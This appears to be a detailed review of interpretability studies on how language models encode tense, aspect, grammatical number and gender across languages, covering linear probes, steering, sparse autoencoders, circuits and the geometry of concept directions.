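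The test sentences formed three clusters when plotted along the three tense directions. Differences between tenses accounted for 72 per cent of the variance in these positions in Qwen and 63 per cent in Llama. The clusters were not sharply separated, with silhouette scores of only 0.39 in Qwen and 0.27 in Llama. These scores approach 1 when every point is much closer to its own cluster than to any other. All these figures come from the embedding layer, so the "future" cluster may be little more than a cluster of sentences containing "will". The four aspects formed clusters of similar quality.

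The researchers report that the directions for past, present and future are roughly at right angles to each other. If so, the past and future directions are not opposites, as they would be if tense were a single line with the present in the middle.

### What a right angle shows

To compare tense with aspect, the researchers gave each direction a length equal to the average strength of its class, then subtracted one vector from another:

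- tense axis = future − past
- aspect axis = progressive − perfect

The cosine similarity of the two axes in layer 7 of Llama was 0.02, an angle of 89 degrees. The average over all such pairs of contrasts, in the layers where steering worked best, was 0.045 in Llama and 0.118 in Qwen.

Because the axes are nearly perpendicular, a change along one should barely affect a reading of the other. But we would also expect a cosine near zero from two unrelated directions. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. Qwen's average of 0.118 is about seven times the typical value for its 3,584 dimensions, which suggests a small but real overlap.

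A right angle also can't show that the model treats tense and aspect as separate properties. Suppose it gave each of the twelve forms its own direction, at right angles to the other eleven, with no common element for "past" or "progressive". If all forms were equally common, the average for each tense would be the average of its four forms, and the average for each aspect would be the average of its three. Only four forms contribute to both axes:

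| Form | Sign on tense axis | Sign on aspect axis | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future progressive | + | + | + |
| Future perfect | + | − | − |
| Past progressive | − | + | − |
| Past perfect | − | − | + |

The products cancel, so axes built from these averages would be at exactly 90 degrees to each other even if the model had stored twelve unrelated items. A sharper test would be to find the tense axis using only progressive sentences and check whether it also separates the tenses of perfect sentences.

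### Steering a sentence into another tense

Klerings and colleagues next tested whether the directions affect what the models write. At every step of generation, they changed the activation of the newest token in one layer. They compared three changes, where t is the direction of the target form and s the direction of the form the sentence would otherwise have:

- adding the target: x_new = x + αt
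- also subtracting the source: x_new = x + αt − αs
- also removing only what is there of the source: x_new = x + αt − (x·s)s

In the simplest task, the model could write any sentence. In a second task, the prompt showed two sentences, each repeated, and then a third for the model to repeat. In another, the two examples changed a sentence's form, for instance from "I have been walking through the park" to "I have walked through the park". The steering always targeted a form that the examples did not call for, so it had to overcome the pattern in the prompt.

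To score the results, the researchers followed Brinkmann and colleagues in running each finished sentence through the model again without steering and using the probes to classify it. Efficacy is the share of outputs that had the target form and were not degenerate. An output was degenerate if it lacked a verb or kept repeating itself.

In free generation, efficacy for tense was 94 per cent in Llama and 96 per cent in Qwen, but for aspect it was only 66 and 51 per cent. In the tasks with examples, the best result was 73 per cent, for tense in Qwen, and efficacy for aspect was as low as 18 per cent in both models.

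These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best layer and steering strength in a large search. In free generation, an unsteered sentence already has one of the three tenses, so if every prompt counted for every target, a model that ignored the steering would still succeed about a third of the time for tense and a quarter for aspect. The results of 94 and 96 per cent are far above that baseline. In the tasks with examples, the researchers excluded sentences already in the target form.

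LDA directions had almost no effect in the CausalGym comparison. They may do better here because researchers can choose how strongly to steer, which they can't do when swapping activations between real sentences.

The required strength of the push (α) was about 5 to 25 in Llama and 100 to 250 in Qwen, and it tended to be higher in later layers. Activation vectors are longer in Qwen, and in both models they grow from layer to layer. The component along the original tense or aspect grows with them, so a fixed push becomes relatively weaker.

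Subtracting the source often lowered steering performance, by an average of 4 per cent in Llama and 12.5 per cent in Qwen. One possible reason is that the subtraction overshoots. If an activation has a component of 3 along the present-tense direction and α is 15, subtracting 15 times that direction leaves −12, which may be a value that no real sentence produces. The third method leaves 0, and it avoided most of the harm.

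### Side effects, and the best moment to steer

Steering changed the content of the sentences as well as the verb. When asked for a random sentence, Llama wrote about the sun shining in the sky. When steered towards the present tense, it wrote as a 25-year-old student at an American university, and when steered towards the future, it wrote about going to the shop for milk. Steering towards the present also produced 25-year-olds on two other prompts. The steering direction may encode some of the subject matter that usually accompanies a tense, or strong steering may limit the model to a few stock sentences.

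The researchers measured this drift with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts using another model's activations. The average similarity between successfully steered sentences and the unsteered ones was 0.56 in free generation, 0.69 in the repetition task and 0.77 in the task that changed the form. The examples in the prompt limit this drift, but they also make the verb harder to change.

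Steering tense also tended to change aspect, and vice versa. The success rate averaged below 50 per cent, counting only outputs that had the target form, kept the other property and were not degenerate. This tests independence more directly than the angle between the axes does, and it gives much weaker evidence that tense and aspect are independent. A large change in one layer passes through many nonlinear steps before it reaches the output, so the two properties can affect each other later even if their original directions are at right angles.

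A small case study varied the position of the steering, with two target tenses and three examples for each of the tasks with a pattern to follow. In one example, Llama had to repeat "It is snowing" while the researchers pushed it towards the past:

| Where the researchers added the past direction | Output |
| --- | --- |
| Both verb words in the prompt | It was snowing. |
| Only the last part of the verb in the prompt | It is snowing. |
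| "It" in the output, just before the verb | It was snowing. |
| The verb in the output, once it had begun | It is snowing. |
| The newest token at every step | It was a day |

At "It", the model is about to produce "is" or "was", so steering there can determine the tense. Steering after the verb is too late to change its tense but can still disturb the rest of the sentence, as "It was a day" suggests. The main experiments steered at every step, which may explain some of their drift and repetition. Changing the prompt worked only in the repetition task, and only when the researchers changed all the verb's tokens.

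### From "abolish" to "abolished"

*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) also examines the position just before the verb, tracing how a model forms the past tense there. It uses prompts such as "Today I abandon. Yesterday I abandoned. Today I abolish. Yesterday I". A model normally compares only its final vector with the vocabulary, but the researchers made this comparison after every layer to see which word ranked highest. Typically the present form ranked highest first, and the past form replaced it about two-thirds of the way through the network, usually because of what a feed-forward layer added to the residual stream.

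The researchers tested whether this addition depends on the particular verb. They saved the feed-forward output from one example, then ran GPT-2 Medium on a new input and replaced the outputs of its last six feed-forward layers with the saved one. The new input was a string of random words in which a different verb recurred, so the model would normally repeat that verb. Nothing in the input called for the past tense.

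With the saved vector in place, the correct past form rose from about seventh to third in the model's ranking of next words. For irregular verbs, it rose from about sixth to third, even though no spelling rule about "-ed" turns "go" into "went". The model seems to move from present to past in roughly the same way for regular and irregular verbs, much as the step from "walk" to "walked" parallels the step from "swim" to "swam" in older word vectors.

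However, the past form came first in only 7.8 per cent of cases. The same method put the right word first in 53.5 per cent of cases when the task was capitalising a word, and in 21.3 per cent when it was naming a country's capital. The vector had no real effect for about a fifth of verbs, and its effect was smaller in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The vector pushes the model towards the past form but is not a complete rule for making it.

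The model must first infer from the prompt that it should apply such a change. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for how the model represents this task. Their prompts listed pairs of words that demonstrated a task, such as present-tense verbs with their past forms. They averaged each attention head's output over these prompts, then gave the model prompts with the answers shuffled to obscure the task. They inserted one head's average output at a time to find which heads did most to restore the right answer. For each task, they summed the average outputs of just ten of GPT-J's 448 heads to get a "function vector".

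Adding this vector made the model perform the task on a single word with no examples. Average accuracy across six tasks, one of which was turning present tense into past, rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent in GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent in the largest Llama 2 model. These figures include only words that the model handled correctly when given ten examples. The vector worked when the researchers added it in the early or middle layers but had much less effect in the late ones. It therefore seems to start a computation that later layers carry out, which would fit the feed-forward update in GPT-2 Medium.

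Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, studied attention heads and feed-forward layers together in one small model, Qwen2-0.5B. Their prompts followed the pattern "Now I visit. Yesterday I also", with 62 regular verbs. They found three kinds of component:

- Two heads in layer 19 favour past-tense words in general, such as "was" and "were". When the researchers ablated them, the correct past form kept its rank, but its present-tense counterpart rose by an average of 83 places. These heads seem to hold the present form down.
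- Three heads in layer 21 promote the verb from the prompt in all its forms. Without them, past forms fell by 142 places and present forms by 221.
- The feed-forward layers at the end of the network select the form. Without them, the share of cases in which the model preferred the past form to the present one fell from 97.4 to 47.4 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

After the last of these ablations, the model ranked "visited" below words like "visit", so it still had the right verb but had lost the inflection. The same ablation barely affected the equivalent task in Chinese, whose verbs do not change form for tense, so it probably did not simply damage the model's ability to predict words. The evidence for this division of labour is good for one small model and regular verbs, but Zhang and colleagues caution that the heads do not entirely separate a verb's meaning from its tense.

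### Verb form or time?

In all these experiments, the verb form matches the time. "Yesterday" comes with a past form, and the sentences that Klerings and colleagues labelled "past" are those with past-tense verbs. They note that the categories blur in sentences like "Tomorrow I leave for Paris", which has a present form and a future meaning. A model that tracked only verb forms could produce every result so far. Models do have access to these forms, since *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that linear probes on English words identify inflection with an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 in every layer.

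van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, came closer to time itself. They gave models the words "In 1960 there", with the year varying, and compared the probabilities of "was" and "were" with those of "is", "are" and "will". The first year for which the past forms are no longer more probable serves as the model's implied present. In 13 models without instruction training, this year differed from the end of the training data by an average of only ten months. The models thus choose a verb form that fits the date, even though the prompt contains no other verb.

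Using DAS, the researchers found a single direction in OLMo2-7B that controls this choice. It lies at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22. Swapping in its value from another year changed the verb to match. They found no such direction in an untrained model, so this is probably not the kind of false positive that DAS produced in CausalGym. But in early layers, swapping in values from four-digit numbers that were not dates also worked more than 90 per cent of the time. The direction there represents something like "a number that would be a past year" rather than a time that the sentence refers to.

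The researchers then told models that the current year was a different year between 1900 and 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B that had learned to use such statements named the stated year correctly in 94.6 per cent of cases, but changed its verb forms to match in only 1.7 per cent. When told that the year was 1988, it gave 1988 as the current year but still preferred past forms for every year up to 2021. The best of nine newer Gemma and Qwen models moved its verb forms to the right year in 53.3 per cent of cases, and the other eight all scored below 40 per cent. The models' choice of tense seems to depend more on associations between years and tenses in the training data than on any representation of the present. Counts of how often each tense follows "In" and a year in that data gave a similar pattern.

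Even this limited success disappeared when the prompt named an event instead of a year. For "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", two OLMo2 models favoured the past tense, although their training data ended before the 2026 games. But small models may not know the date, and people mostly write "during" before a named event when looking back on it.

Aspect gives a cleaner test, because a verb's form can leave open whether an action was completed. "The boy was running" implies that the boy ran, but "the carpenter was building a gazebo" does not imply that the carpenter built one. In *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, Ma and Miyao (2026) wrote 400 examples around this contrast and asked seven models whether statements such as "the carpenter built a gazebo" were true, false or unknown. Two of the models were the same versions of Llama and Qwen that Klerings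 and colleagues had studied. When the text did not say whether the action was finished, Llama answered that it was in 98 per cent of cases and Qwen in 53 per cent. When the text added an event that prevented completion, such as a storm destroying the frame before the roof was on, Llama still gave this answer in 51 per cent of cases and Qwen in 55 per cent.

Prompts that told the models to imagine interruptions corrected the error in Llama, but Llama then also stopped accepting that "was running" implies "ran". Larger model size helped more. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, treated every unfinished action as complete, while the 32-billion-parameter model answered correctly in 91 per cent of the cases that left completion open.

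People are not perfectly logical about these sentences either. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, compared seven models with human readers on short stories in which, for example, Lena either "ran" or "was running" down the stairs:

| Verb in the story | Statement to judge | Expected answer | Models correct | People correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
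| ran | Lena downstairs | True | 88% | 88% |
| ran | Lena not downstairs | False | 89% | 93% |
| was running | Lena downstairs | False | 35% | 61% |
| was running | Lena not downstairs | True | 18% | 71% |

The models matched people on completed events but did much worse on ongoing ones. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because readers could also answer "can't decide", which does not match the expected answer here, although Ma and Miyao require "unknown" for the carpenter. GPT-4o was the strongest model tested, so newer models may well do better.

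Models can also lose aspect when they rewrite a text. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026) tested seven models that condense facts about users into notes. The models turned between 52 and 73 per cent of perfect progressives into plain statements about the present, as when "has been training as a nurse" might become "is a trainee nurse". This does not prove that the models misread the original, since a summary has to leave something out. DeepSeek's model also dropped "for now" in all 128 cases, usually replacing it with a date.

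Ma and Miyao argue that the models represent the difference between "was building" and "built", but that a bias toward projects succeeding overrides it. Their evidence that the models represent the difference is weak, because they measured it in BERT, which was not one of the seven models. The probes of Klerings and colleagues are more relevant, since they identified aspect almost perfectly in the same Llama model that got 98 per cent of the open cases wrong. But those probes could have succeeded by detecting "was" and "-ing". To find out whether Llama also represents the gazebo as unfinished, researchers would need to train probes on outcomes, using sentences with the same verb form.

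## Do models use the same grammatical features in every language?

Most of the experiments on tense used English sentences, so it is hard to tell a feature for the past tense from a feature for "was" and "-ed". Comparing languages helps, because the French "marchait" and the Turkish "aradı" are also past forms but look nothing like "walked". A feature that responds to all three can't just be detecting English spelling.

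Brinkmann and colleagues made this comparison in two models of similar size. Llama-3-8B's training text was over 90 per cent English, whereas Aya-23-8B is designed to support 23 languages.

### Which features matter in which language

The researchers used sentences in Aya's 23 languages from Universal Dependencies, a collection that labels the grammar of every word. For each language and each concept, such as the past tense in German, they trained a linear probe on activations from the model's middle layer. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features, and attribution patching to estimate how much each feature contributed to the probe's logit. A few features accounted for most of the effect, so they kept the 32 most influential for each probe and compared the lists across languages.

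They measured overlap as the number of entries on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It reached 50 per cent for some concepts. For two lists of 32, this means sharing about 21 entries:

21 / (32 + 32 − 21) = 49%

One dictionary entry was among the most influential in all 15 languages that inflect for gender. The dictionary has about 33,000 entries, so two lists of entries chosen at random would rarely share even one. Languages shared more of their influential entries for concepts that exist in more languages, such as number. With few exceptions, the overlap was similar in Llama and Aya, so shared features don't seem to require a balanced mix of languages in training.

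To see how much the probes relied on these entries, the researchers ablated every entry that was on the lists of at least two of the 23 languages. In Llama, the probes' average accuracy fell to 61 per cent, which is close to chance. Some of these entries could be shared only by two similar languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, but ablating just the most widely shared quarter still reduced accuracy to 64 per cent. Entries that matter in many languages therefore carry most of the information that the probes use. The experiment does not show that Llama itself uses these entries, because it tests only the probes.

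Different concepts also shared some entries, with an average overlap of 13.9 per cent between two concepts. Masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6 per cent. Brinkmann and colleagues explain that many languages express the two together. The French pronoun "il", for example, is both masculine and singular, and changing either property changes the word. An entry that responds to such words would help both probes.

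### Changing the grammar of a translation

To test the entries on the model's own output, the researchers had Llama translate sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while they changed one entry. They chose one entry each for tense, number and gender, picking those whose activations were easiest to interpret. Turkish has no grammatical gender, so they tested only tense and number in that language.

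At each step of the translation, they set the chosen entry at the newest token to a multiple of its highest observed value and kept the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. If the entry represents tense in general, the same change should turn a present-tense sentence into a past-tense one in any of the four languages. They then used the probes to classify the finished translations, with 64 examples for each combination of concept and languages.

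Changing a single entry often flipped the probe's label for the intended concept, though for some concepts it often failed to. The labels for the other concepts rarely changed. These results are better evidence of shared features than the ablations, because the change affected text that the model wrote.

The sentences came from simple templates, however, and results were less reliable on ordinary text. Some interventions failed, others produced nonsense such as endless repetition, and the researchers had to tune the strength of the intervention for each concept and language. Some entries that strongly affected a probe also had little effect on what the model wrote. The middle layer may therefore contain shared entries that help to recognise a tense but not to produce it.

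### From "men" to "are"

These experiments show that an entry affects the output, but not the steps in between. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) traces those steps for English number agreement in Pythia-70M, a model with only six layers. After "the men in the park", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun, "park", is singular.

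They trained sparse autoencoders on what each attention and feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream, and on the tables of token vectors at the start and end of the model. A feature had to pass two main tests. First, its values had to differ clearly between singular and plural sentences, with a Cliff's delta cut-off of 0.7 in either direction. Cliff's delta is 1 if every plural value is higher than every singular one and 0 if neither group tends to be higher. Second, swapping the feature's value between paired sentences had to change the model's preference across 367 pairs of verb forms, such as "goes" and "go". Using many verbs matters because the choice between "is" and "are" alone could also reflect how likely the model is to use a progressive.

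Both tests were necessary. One feature strongly promoted plural verbs when the researchers set its value at the end of phrases like "The dogs that the cat sees". But its normal value there depended on whether "cat" was singular or plural, so the model wasn't using it to make the verb agree with "dogs".

The features that passed suggest the following route through the model:

1. The learned vector for "men" already contains plural features. One responds mainly to groups of people, such as "women" and "children", and another mainly to objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks". The first feed-forward layer adds further plural features.
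2. Attention carries the plural information to "park", where the model has to predict the verb. Some of it goes there directly, and some goes through "in", the word right after the noun.
3. At "park", the plural information suppresses a feature that otherwise promotes singular verbs such as "is" and "includes". It also activates a feature that promotes "are" and "have", but this matters less than the suppression.

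The route through "in" resembles the way GPT-2 gathers sentiment on the neutral word "movie". Along this route, a plural noun suppresses a singular feature at "in" that would otherwise inhibit a plural-verb feature at "park".

This route also helps explain some of the model's mistakes. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should agree with "minister". But Pythia copies the plural information from "lawyers" to every later word in the clause, including "minister", which makes a plural verb more likely. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the copied feature from the last word of such sentences, much of this effect disappeared.

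The circuit shows how the model transmits number, but not how it identifies the subject. To find out what makes "park" attend to "men" rather than to another noun, the researchers looked for a "subject" feature in the vectors that an attention head uses to compute relevance. Ablating single features from one of these vectors cut the transfer of plural information by more than half for 11.0 per cent of the features, which was no better than the 11.6 per cent for random directions.

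### A marked plural and a default singular

A model could encode number in two ways. It could use a two-ended axis, with plural at one end and singular at the other. Or it could mark the plural and treat any noun without the mark as singular. Linguists call this second kind of contrast privative. In a simple numerical version:

| Encoding | Singular noun | Plural noun | After setting the value to 0 |
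| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-ended | −1 | +1 | Undecided |
| Privative | 0 | 1 | Singular |

English nouns look privative, meaning that the plural has a marker and the singular lacks one, as in "dogs" and "dog". In English verbs, the singular "barks" has the ending and the plural "bark" does not. A model that treats singular verbs as the default is therefore not just choosing the shorter form.

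Solinsky and Pakhomov argue that Pythia's encoding of number is privative, meaning that it marks plurals and treats the singular as the unmarked default. Nearly all the number features they found on nouns were high for plurals and low for singulars. They found features that were high for singular nouns only in a set of especially long sentences. The suppression of a default singular verb fits this pattern. They also searched the token vectors of two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found one dominant plural feature in each. The search also found a few weaker plural features and one singular feature, which was in Llama.

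They also tested whether it is easier to remove the plural than to add it. They put a feature's value from the singular sentence into the plural one, and vice versa, and calculated how far the model's verb preference moved:

strength = (score after the swap − original score) / (score of the other sentence − original score)

A strength of 100 per cent means that the model treats the altered sentence just like the other one. These are the results for each model's strongest feature in sentences like "The men in the park":

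| Model | Making a plural noun singular | Making a singular noun plural |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 63% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 47% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 67% |

In Pythia and Gemma, removing the plural worked better than adding it, as we would expect if singular is the default. In Llama, adding it worked better, so the replication is only partial.

The asymmetry in Pythia may also arise because later layers promote a plural verb only when several plural features are active at once. Removing any one of them would then have a much larger effect than adding one. For the eight features that passed the tests on these sentences, the effects of removing the plural add up to 353 per cent of the actual difference in preference between the sentences, while the effects of adding it add up to 93 per cent. The removals can't be independent, because their combined effect would then be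 more than three times the actual difference.

The shortage of singular features may also come from the sparse autoencoder itself. Suppose the model represents number on an axis with singular at −1 and plural at +1. If the constant term b in the autoencoder's reconstructions is at −1, a single entry with strength 0 for singular nouns and 2 for plural ones describes the axis perfectly. Training favours this solution because it uses fewer entries, especially if singular nouns are more common. A privative dictionary, which marks only the plural, therefore doesn't prove that the model's own encoding is privative.

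*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) gives more direct evidence of a two-ended axis at the point where a model chooses the verb. The evidence comes from subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B, an earlier model than Gemma-2-2B. One attention head in layer 13 adds the subject's number (singular or plural) to the last token along a single direction. A neuron in the same layer's feed-forward step takes a positive value after plural subjects, promoting "are" and "were", and a negative value after singular ones, promoting "is" and "has". Neurons in many models can't have large negative values, but Gemma's design allows them.

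This neuron's sign is more convincing evidence than the head's direction. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that direction with PCA, which subtracts the average before measuring variation, so two groups would fall on opposite sides of zero under either encoding. Both studies may also be right, since a model could mark only the plural on nouns and convert this into a two-ended signal when it predicts a verb. Even Pythia has separate features for singular and plural verbs.

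Solinsky and Pakhomov relate their result to research on language and the brain. Linguists have long treated the plural as the marked number in many languages, and brain studies report stronger responses to plural nouns. They suggest that the asymmetry comes from the language itself, which both people and models learn from, but they don't conclude that the models process language as people do.

### Does agreement work the same way across languages?

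Ferrando and Costa-jussà also tested the number direction in Spanish and found that the same attention head was important in both languages. When they added the direction from English sentences to the head's output in Spanish sentences, Gemma switched from singular to plural verbs, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The most probable words other than verbs stayed mostly the same. The intervention was weaker in Gemma-2-2B, where it greatly reduced the preference for the correct verb form but completely reversed it only for plural subjects.

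Even Pythia-70M shows a hint of this sharing. The feature that promotes "are" and "have" also promotes the Portuguese "são" and the French "sont", which both mean "they are", and the Italian "hanno", which means "they have".

English and Spanish are fairly similar, so *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 languages in models from five families. In 24 of the languages, present-tense verbs change form to agree with the subject. In four, including Chinese, they don't change in any of the contrasts the study tested. English is in between, because "I walk" and "they walk" have the same form and only "she walks" differs.

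The researchers asked the models to complete a conjugation exercise in each language. They patched one attention head at a time, for example from a prompt with "she" into one with "I", and measured how far this restored the verb form for "she". The results showed which heads matter in each language. These maps of heads were clearly similar among languages whose verbs inflect, including languages that are not closely related. They were less similar between these languages and those without inflection. Heads that mattered in two inflecting languages also attended to similar parts of the prompt in both.

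The exercise is artificial, and the researchers kept only prompts that the models completed correctly. Still, the maps were most alike when the measure isolated the choice between two verb forms instead of tracking only the rise in the correct form's logit. This suggests that the sharing has more to do with grammatical agreement than with the exercise's common format.

### Is the shared grammar really English?

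Perhaps these models turn every language into something like English and then apply English grammar. The 2024 study *Do Llamas Work in English?* supports part of this idea. It compared the intermediate activations of Llama-2 models with the vectors for words in their vocabulary. When the models worked in another language, their activations were closer to the English word than to the correct one. The study suggests that the models use concepts biased towards English, rather than English words themselves.

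*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) makes the stronger claim that models choose their words in a space close to English, whatever the input language. This bias toward English was greatest in Gemma and least in Aya. But the study found that words without lexical content do not pass through this space. Languages express much of their grammar through such words and through word endings, so evidence about how a model chooses a noun may not apply to how it chooses a tense.

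The results for agreement are also hard to explain with English grammar alone. Gidi and colleagues found that the English map of attention heads became more like those of the inflecting languages only in the third person singular, where English verbs inflect. If models handled Spanish and Italian verbs by way of English, we would expect the maps to be similar throughout. English is also an unlikely source for the full grammatical gender systems of 15 languages, because it shows gender mainly in pronouns.

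Brinkmann and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders mainly on English text, which is a more serious reason to doubt the overlap they found. Autoencoders trained this way may miss a feature that appears only in Turkish. The feature lists for different languages would then look more alike than the model's real features are. When the autoencoders' reconstructions replaced Llama's activations, the model kept 93 per cent of its ability to predict English and French text, but 85 per cent for Turkish and 81 per cent for Chinese. The autoencoders are therefore useful beyond English, but they miss more in languages that are less like it. Brinkmann and colleagues think the shared concepts are probably biased towards English.

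Other studies looked for features that belong to one language. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features in Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B by how much more strongly they activate in one language than in nine others. Ablating the top two features for a language made the models much worse at predicting text in that language but had far less effect on text in other languages. These features respond to context as well as to individual words. In Gemma-2-2B, a French or Korean noun activated the Spanish feature more at the end of a Spanish sentence than it did alone. Some features were less exclusive than their rank suggests, since in six layers the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish.

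*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) found only 540 language-specific features among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B. The paper counted a feature only if it was active in at least 98 per cent of the texts in its language. This would exclude a feature for, say, one French tense, so the low count does not show that language-specific grammar is rare.

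They found that features shared by at least nine of the 15 languages were mostly in the early and middle layers, while language-specific features were mostly in the middle and late layers. This may be because the model first converts words into representations common to many languages, then converts these into the words and grammar of one language. The overlap that Brinkmann and colleagues measured in the middle layer may therefore be higher than it would be near the output.

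Many seemingly language-specific features may be specific to a writing system instead. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) identified neurons and sparse autoencoder features that respond mainly to one language, then rewrote texts in languages such as Hindi in Latin letters. The rewritten texts activated a largely different set. On a scale where 1 means identical, its overlap was usually below 0.3 with the set for the original script and close to zero with the English set. Shuffling the words changed the sets much less. But because the researchers selected only features that respond mainly to one language, they would have missed a past-tense feature common to all the languages. Testing whether the shared tense features still respond to Hindi in Latin letters would show how far they depend on script.

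Models also differ in how much grammar they share across languages. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in one language and tested them in another. In all five models, some probes transferred, but fewer succeeded across languages than within one. The size of this drop varied greatly between models, and probes transferred most reliably in the Llama models.

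Much of the sharing between languages may be due to similar grammatical categories. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) cites evidence that information about gender transfers best between languages with similar gender systems, and that language family matters less. The paper studies Spanish and French, which both divide nouns into masculine and feminine, so a gender direction that works for both may fail in a language that has a neuter or that groups masculine and feminine together as a common gender.

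## Can one concept be changed without changing others?

When researchers steered a sentence into another tense, its aspect often changed too, although the axes for tense and aspect were almost at right angles. In other experiments, masculine gender and singular number shared many of their most influential dictionary entries. Whether two concepts count as separate depends on whether the test is that their directions are close to 90 degrees apart, that each dictionary entry responds to only one of them, or that changing one in the output leaves the other unchanged.

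### Right angles are not enough

A sparse autoencoder may not learn separate features for tense and sentiment, even when the two concepts have distinct directions. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 in past-tense sentences and −1 in present-tense ones, and the second is 1 in favourable sentences and −1 in unfavourable ones. The directions for tense and sentiment, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are at right angles. The autoencoder could still learn one entry for each combination, such as (0.71, 0.71) for favourable sentences in the past tense. Each sentence then needs one entry with a strength of 1.41. With separate entries for tense and sentiment, it needs two, each with a strength of 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the strengths over the four kinds of sentence add up to 5.7 with the combined entries and 8 with the separate ones, so the sparsity penalty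 favours the combined entries.

Now suppose that training does find separate entries, and that the later layers compute two scores:

- past score = 3x₁
- favourable score = 3x₂ + x₁

Changing an unfavourable present-tense sentence, (−1, −1), to the past tense gives (1, −1). The past score rises from −3 to 3, as intended, but the favourable score also rises, from −4 to −2, so the features' effects are not independent even though the features are distinct. A model might learn such a connection if the past-tense reviews in its training data tended to be more favourable.

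### Concepts as pairs of words

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, formally define when concepts are separable. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, which they call counterfactual pairs. Examples are "accept" and "accepted" for the past tense, and "king" and "queen" for gender. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely whatever the value of the other. Gender and language are separable because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". The change from English to French and the change from English to Russian are not separable, because no word can be the result of both. By the same reasoning, the change from "walk" to "walked" is not separable from the change from "walk" to "walking".

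The account concerns the last step of a language model, where it compares a context vector λ with a vector γ for each word:

P(word) ∝ exp(λ·γ)

A concept can have a direction among the word vectors and another among the context vectors. These invented word vectors show the difference:

| Word | Vector |
| --- | --- |
| walk | (−2, 0) |
| walked | (0, 1) |
| Walk | (0, −1) |
| Walked | (2, 0) |

The step from present to past is always (2, 1), and the step from a lowercase to a capital letter is always (2, −1). These steps are the word directions. The logit of "walked" minus the logit of "walk" is λ·(2, 1), so the word direction for tense works as a probe on the context. Park and colleagues proved that this holds in general, with a scale that depends on the pair of words.

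The word direction is a poor choice for steering, however, because adding (2, 1) to the context raises the past score by 5 but also raises the capital-letter score by 3. A context direction has to raise the past score without changing the capital-letter score. In the example, (1, 2) does this, with changes of 4 and 0. A second theorem is that adding a concept's context direction always makes that concept more probable without affecting any separable concept. This is one reason the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the best one for changing it.

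### Why the ordinary angle may mislead

The two word directions in the example have a cosine similarity of 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees, even though tense and capitalization can each change without the other. Suppose we halve the first number in every word vector and double it in every context vector. The dot products between contexts and words stay the same, so the model's predictions do too. But the word directions are now (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. Training depends only on the predictions, so it doesn't favor either version, and the ordinary angle between two word directions is not necessarily meaningful.

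Park and colleagues therefore look for a different measure, the causal inner product, under which separable concepts are always at right angles. They assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its value for one concept says almost nothing about its value for a separable one. This leads them to

⟨u, u′⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ u′

where u and u′ are word directions and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of all the word vectors. In the example, the variances are 2 and 0.5 and the covariance is 0, so the product of the two directions is (2 × 2)/2 + (1 × −1)/0.5 = 0. Multiplying a word direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ also turns it into the context direction, here (1, 2). LDA makes a similar correction, but with the covariance of recorded activations. The assumption does not single out one formula, and Park and colleagues had no principle for choosing among the candidates, so they took the simplest.

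The researchers tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, including six changes of verb form such as "adds" to "added". The differences between paired words pointed in a consistent direction for every concept except thing to part, such as "bus" to "seats". Under the new measure, the directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles, except within groups of related concepts such as the verb forms. When the researchers added the context direction for gender to prompts where "king" was the expected next word, the probability of "queen" rose relative to "king", but that of the capitalized "King" did not.

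The ordinary dot product also worked fairly well in LLaMA-2, but in Gemma-2B it failed to reflect the meanings of the concepts. This is a reason for caution about the right angle between tense and aspect, which was measured with ordinary cosine similarity. The causal inner product can't be used to check that result, because Park and colleagues did not extend it to the middle layers and their method needs concepts that a single token can express, while "had walked" takes two.

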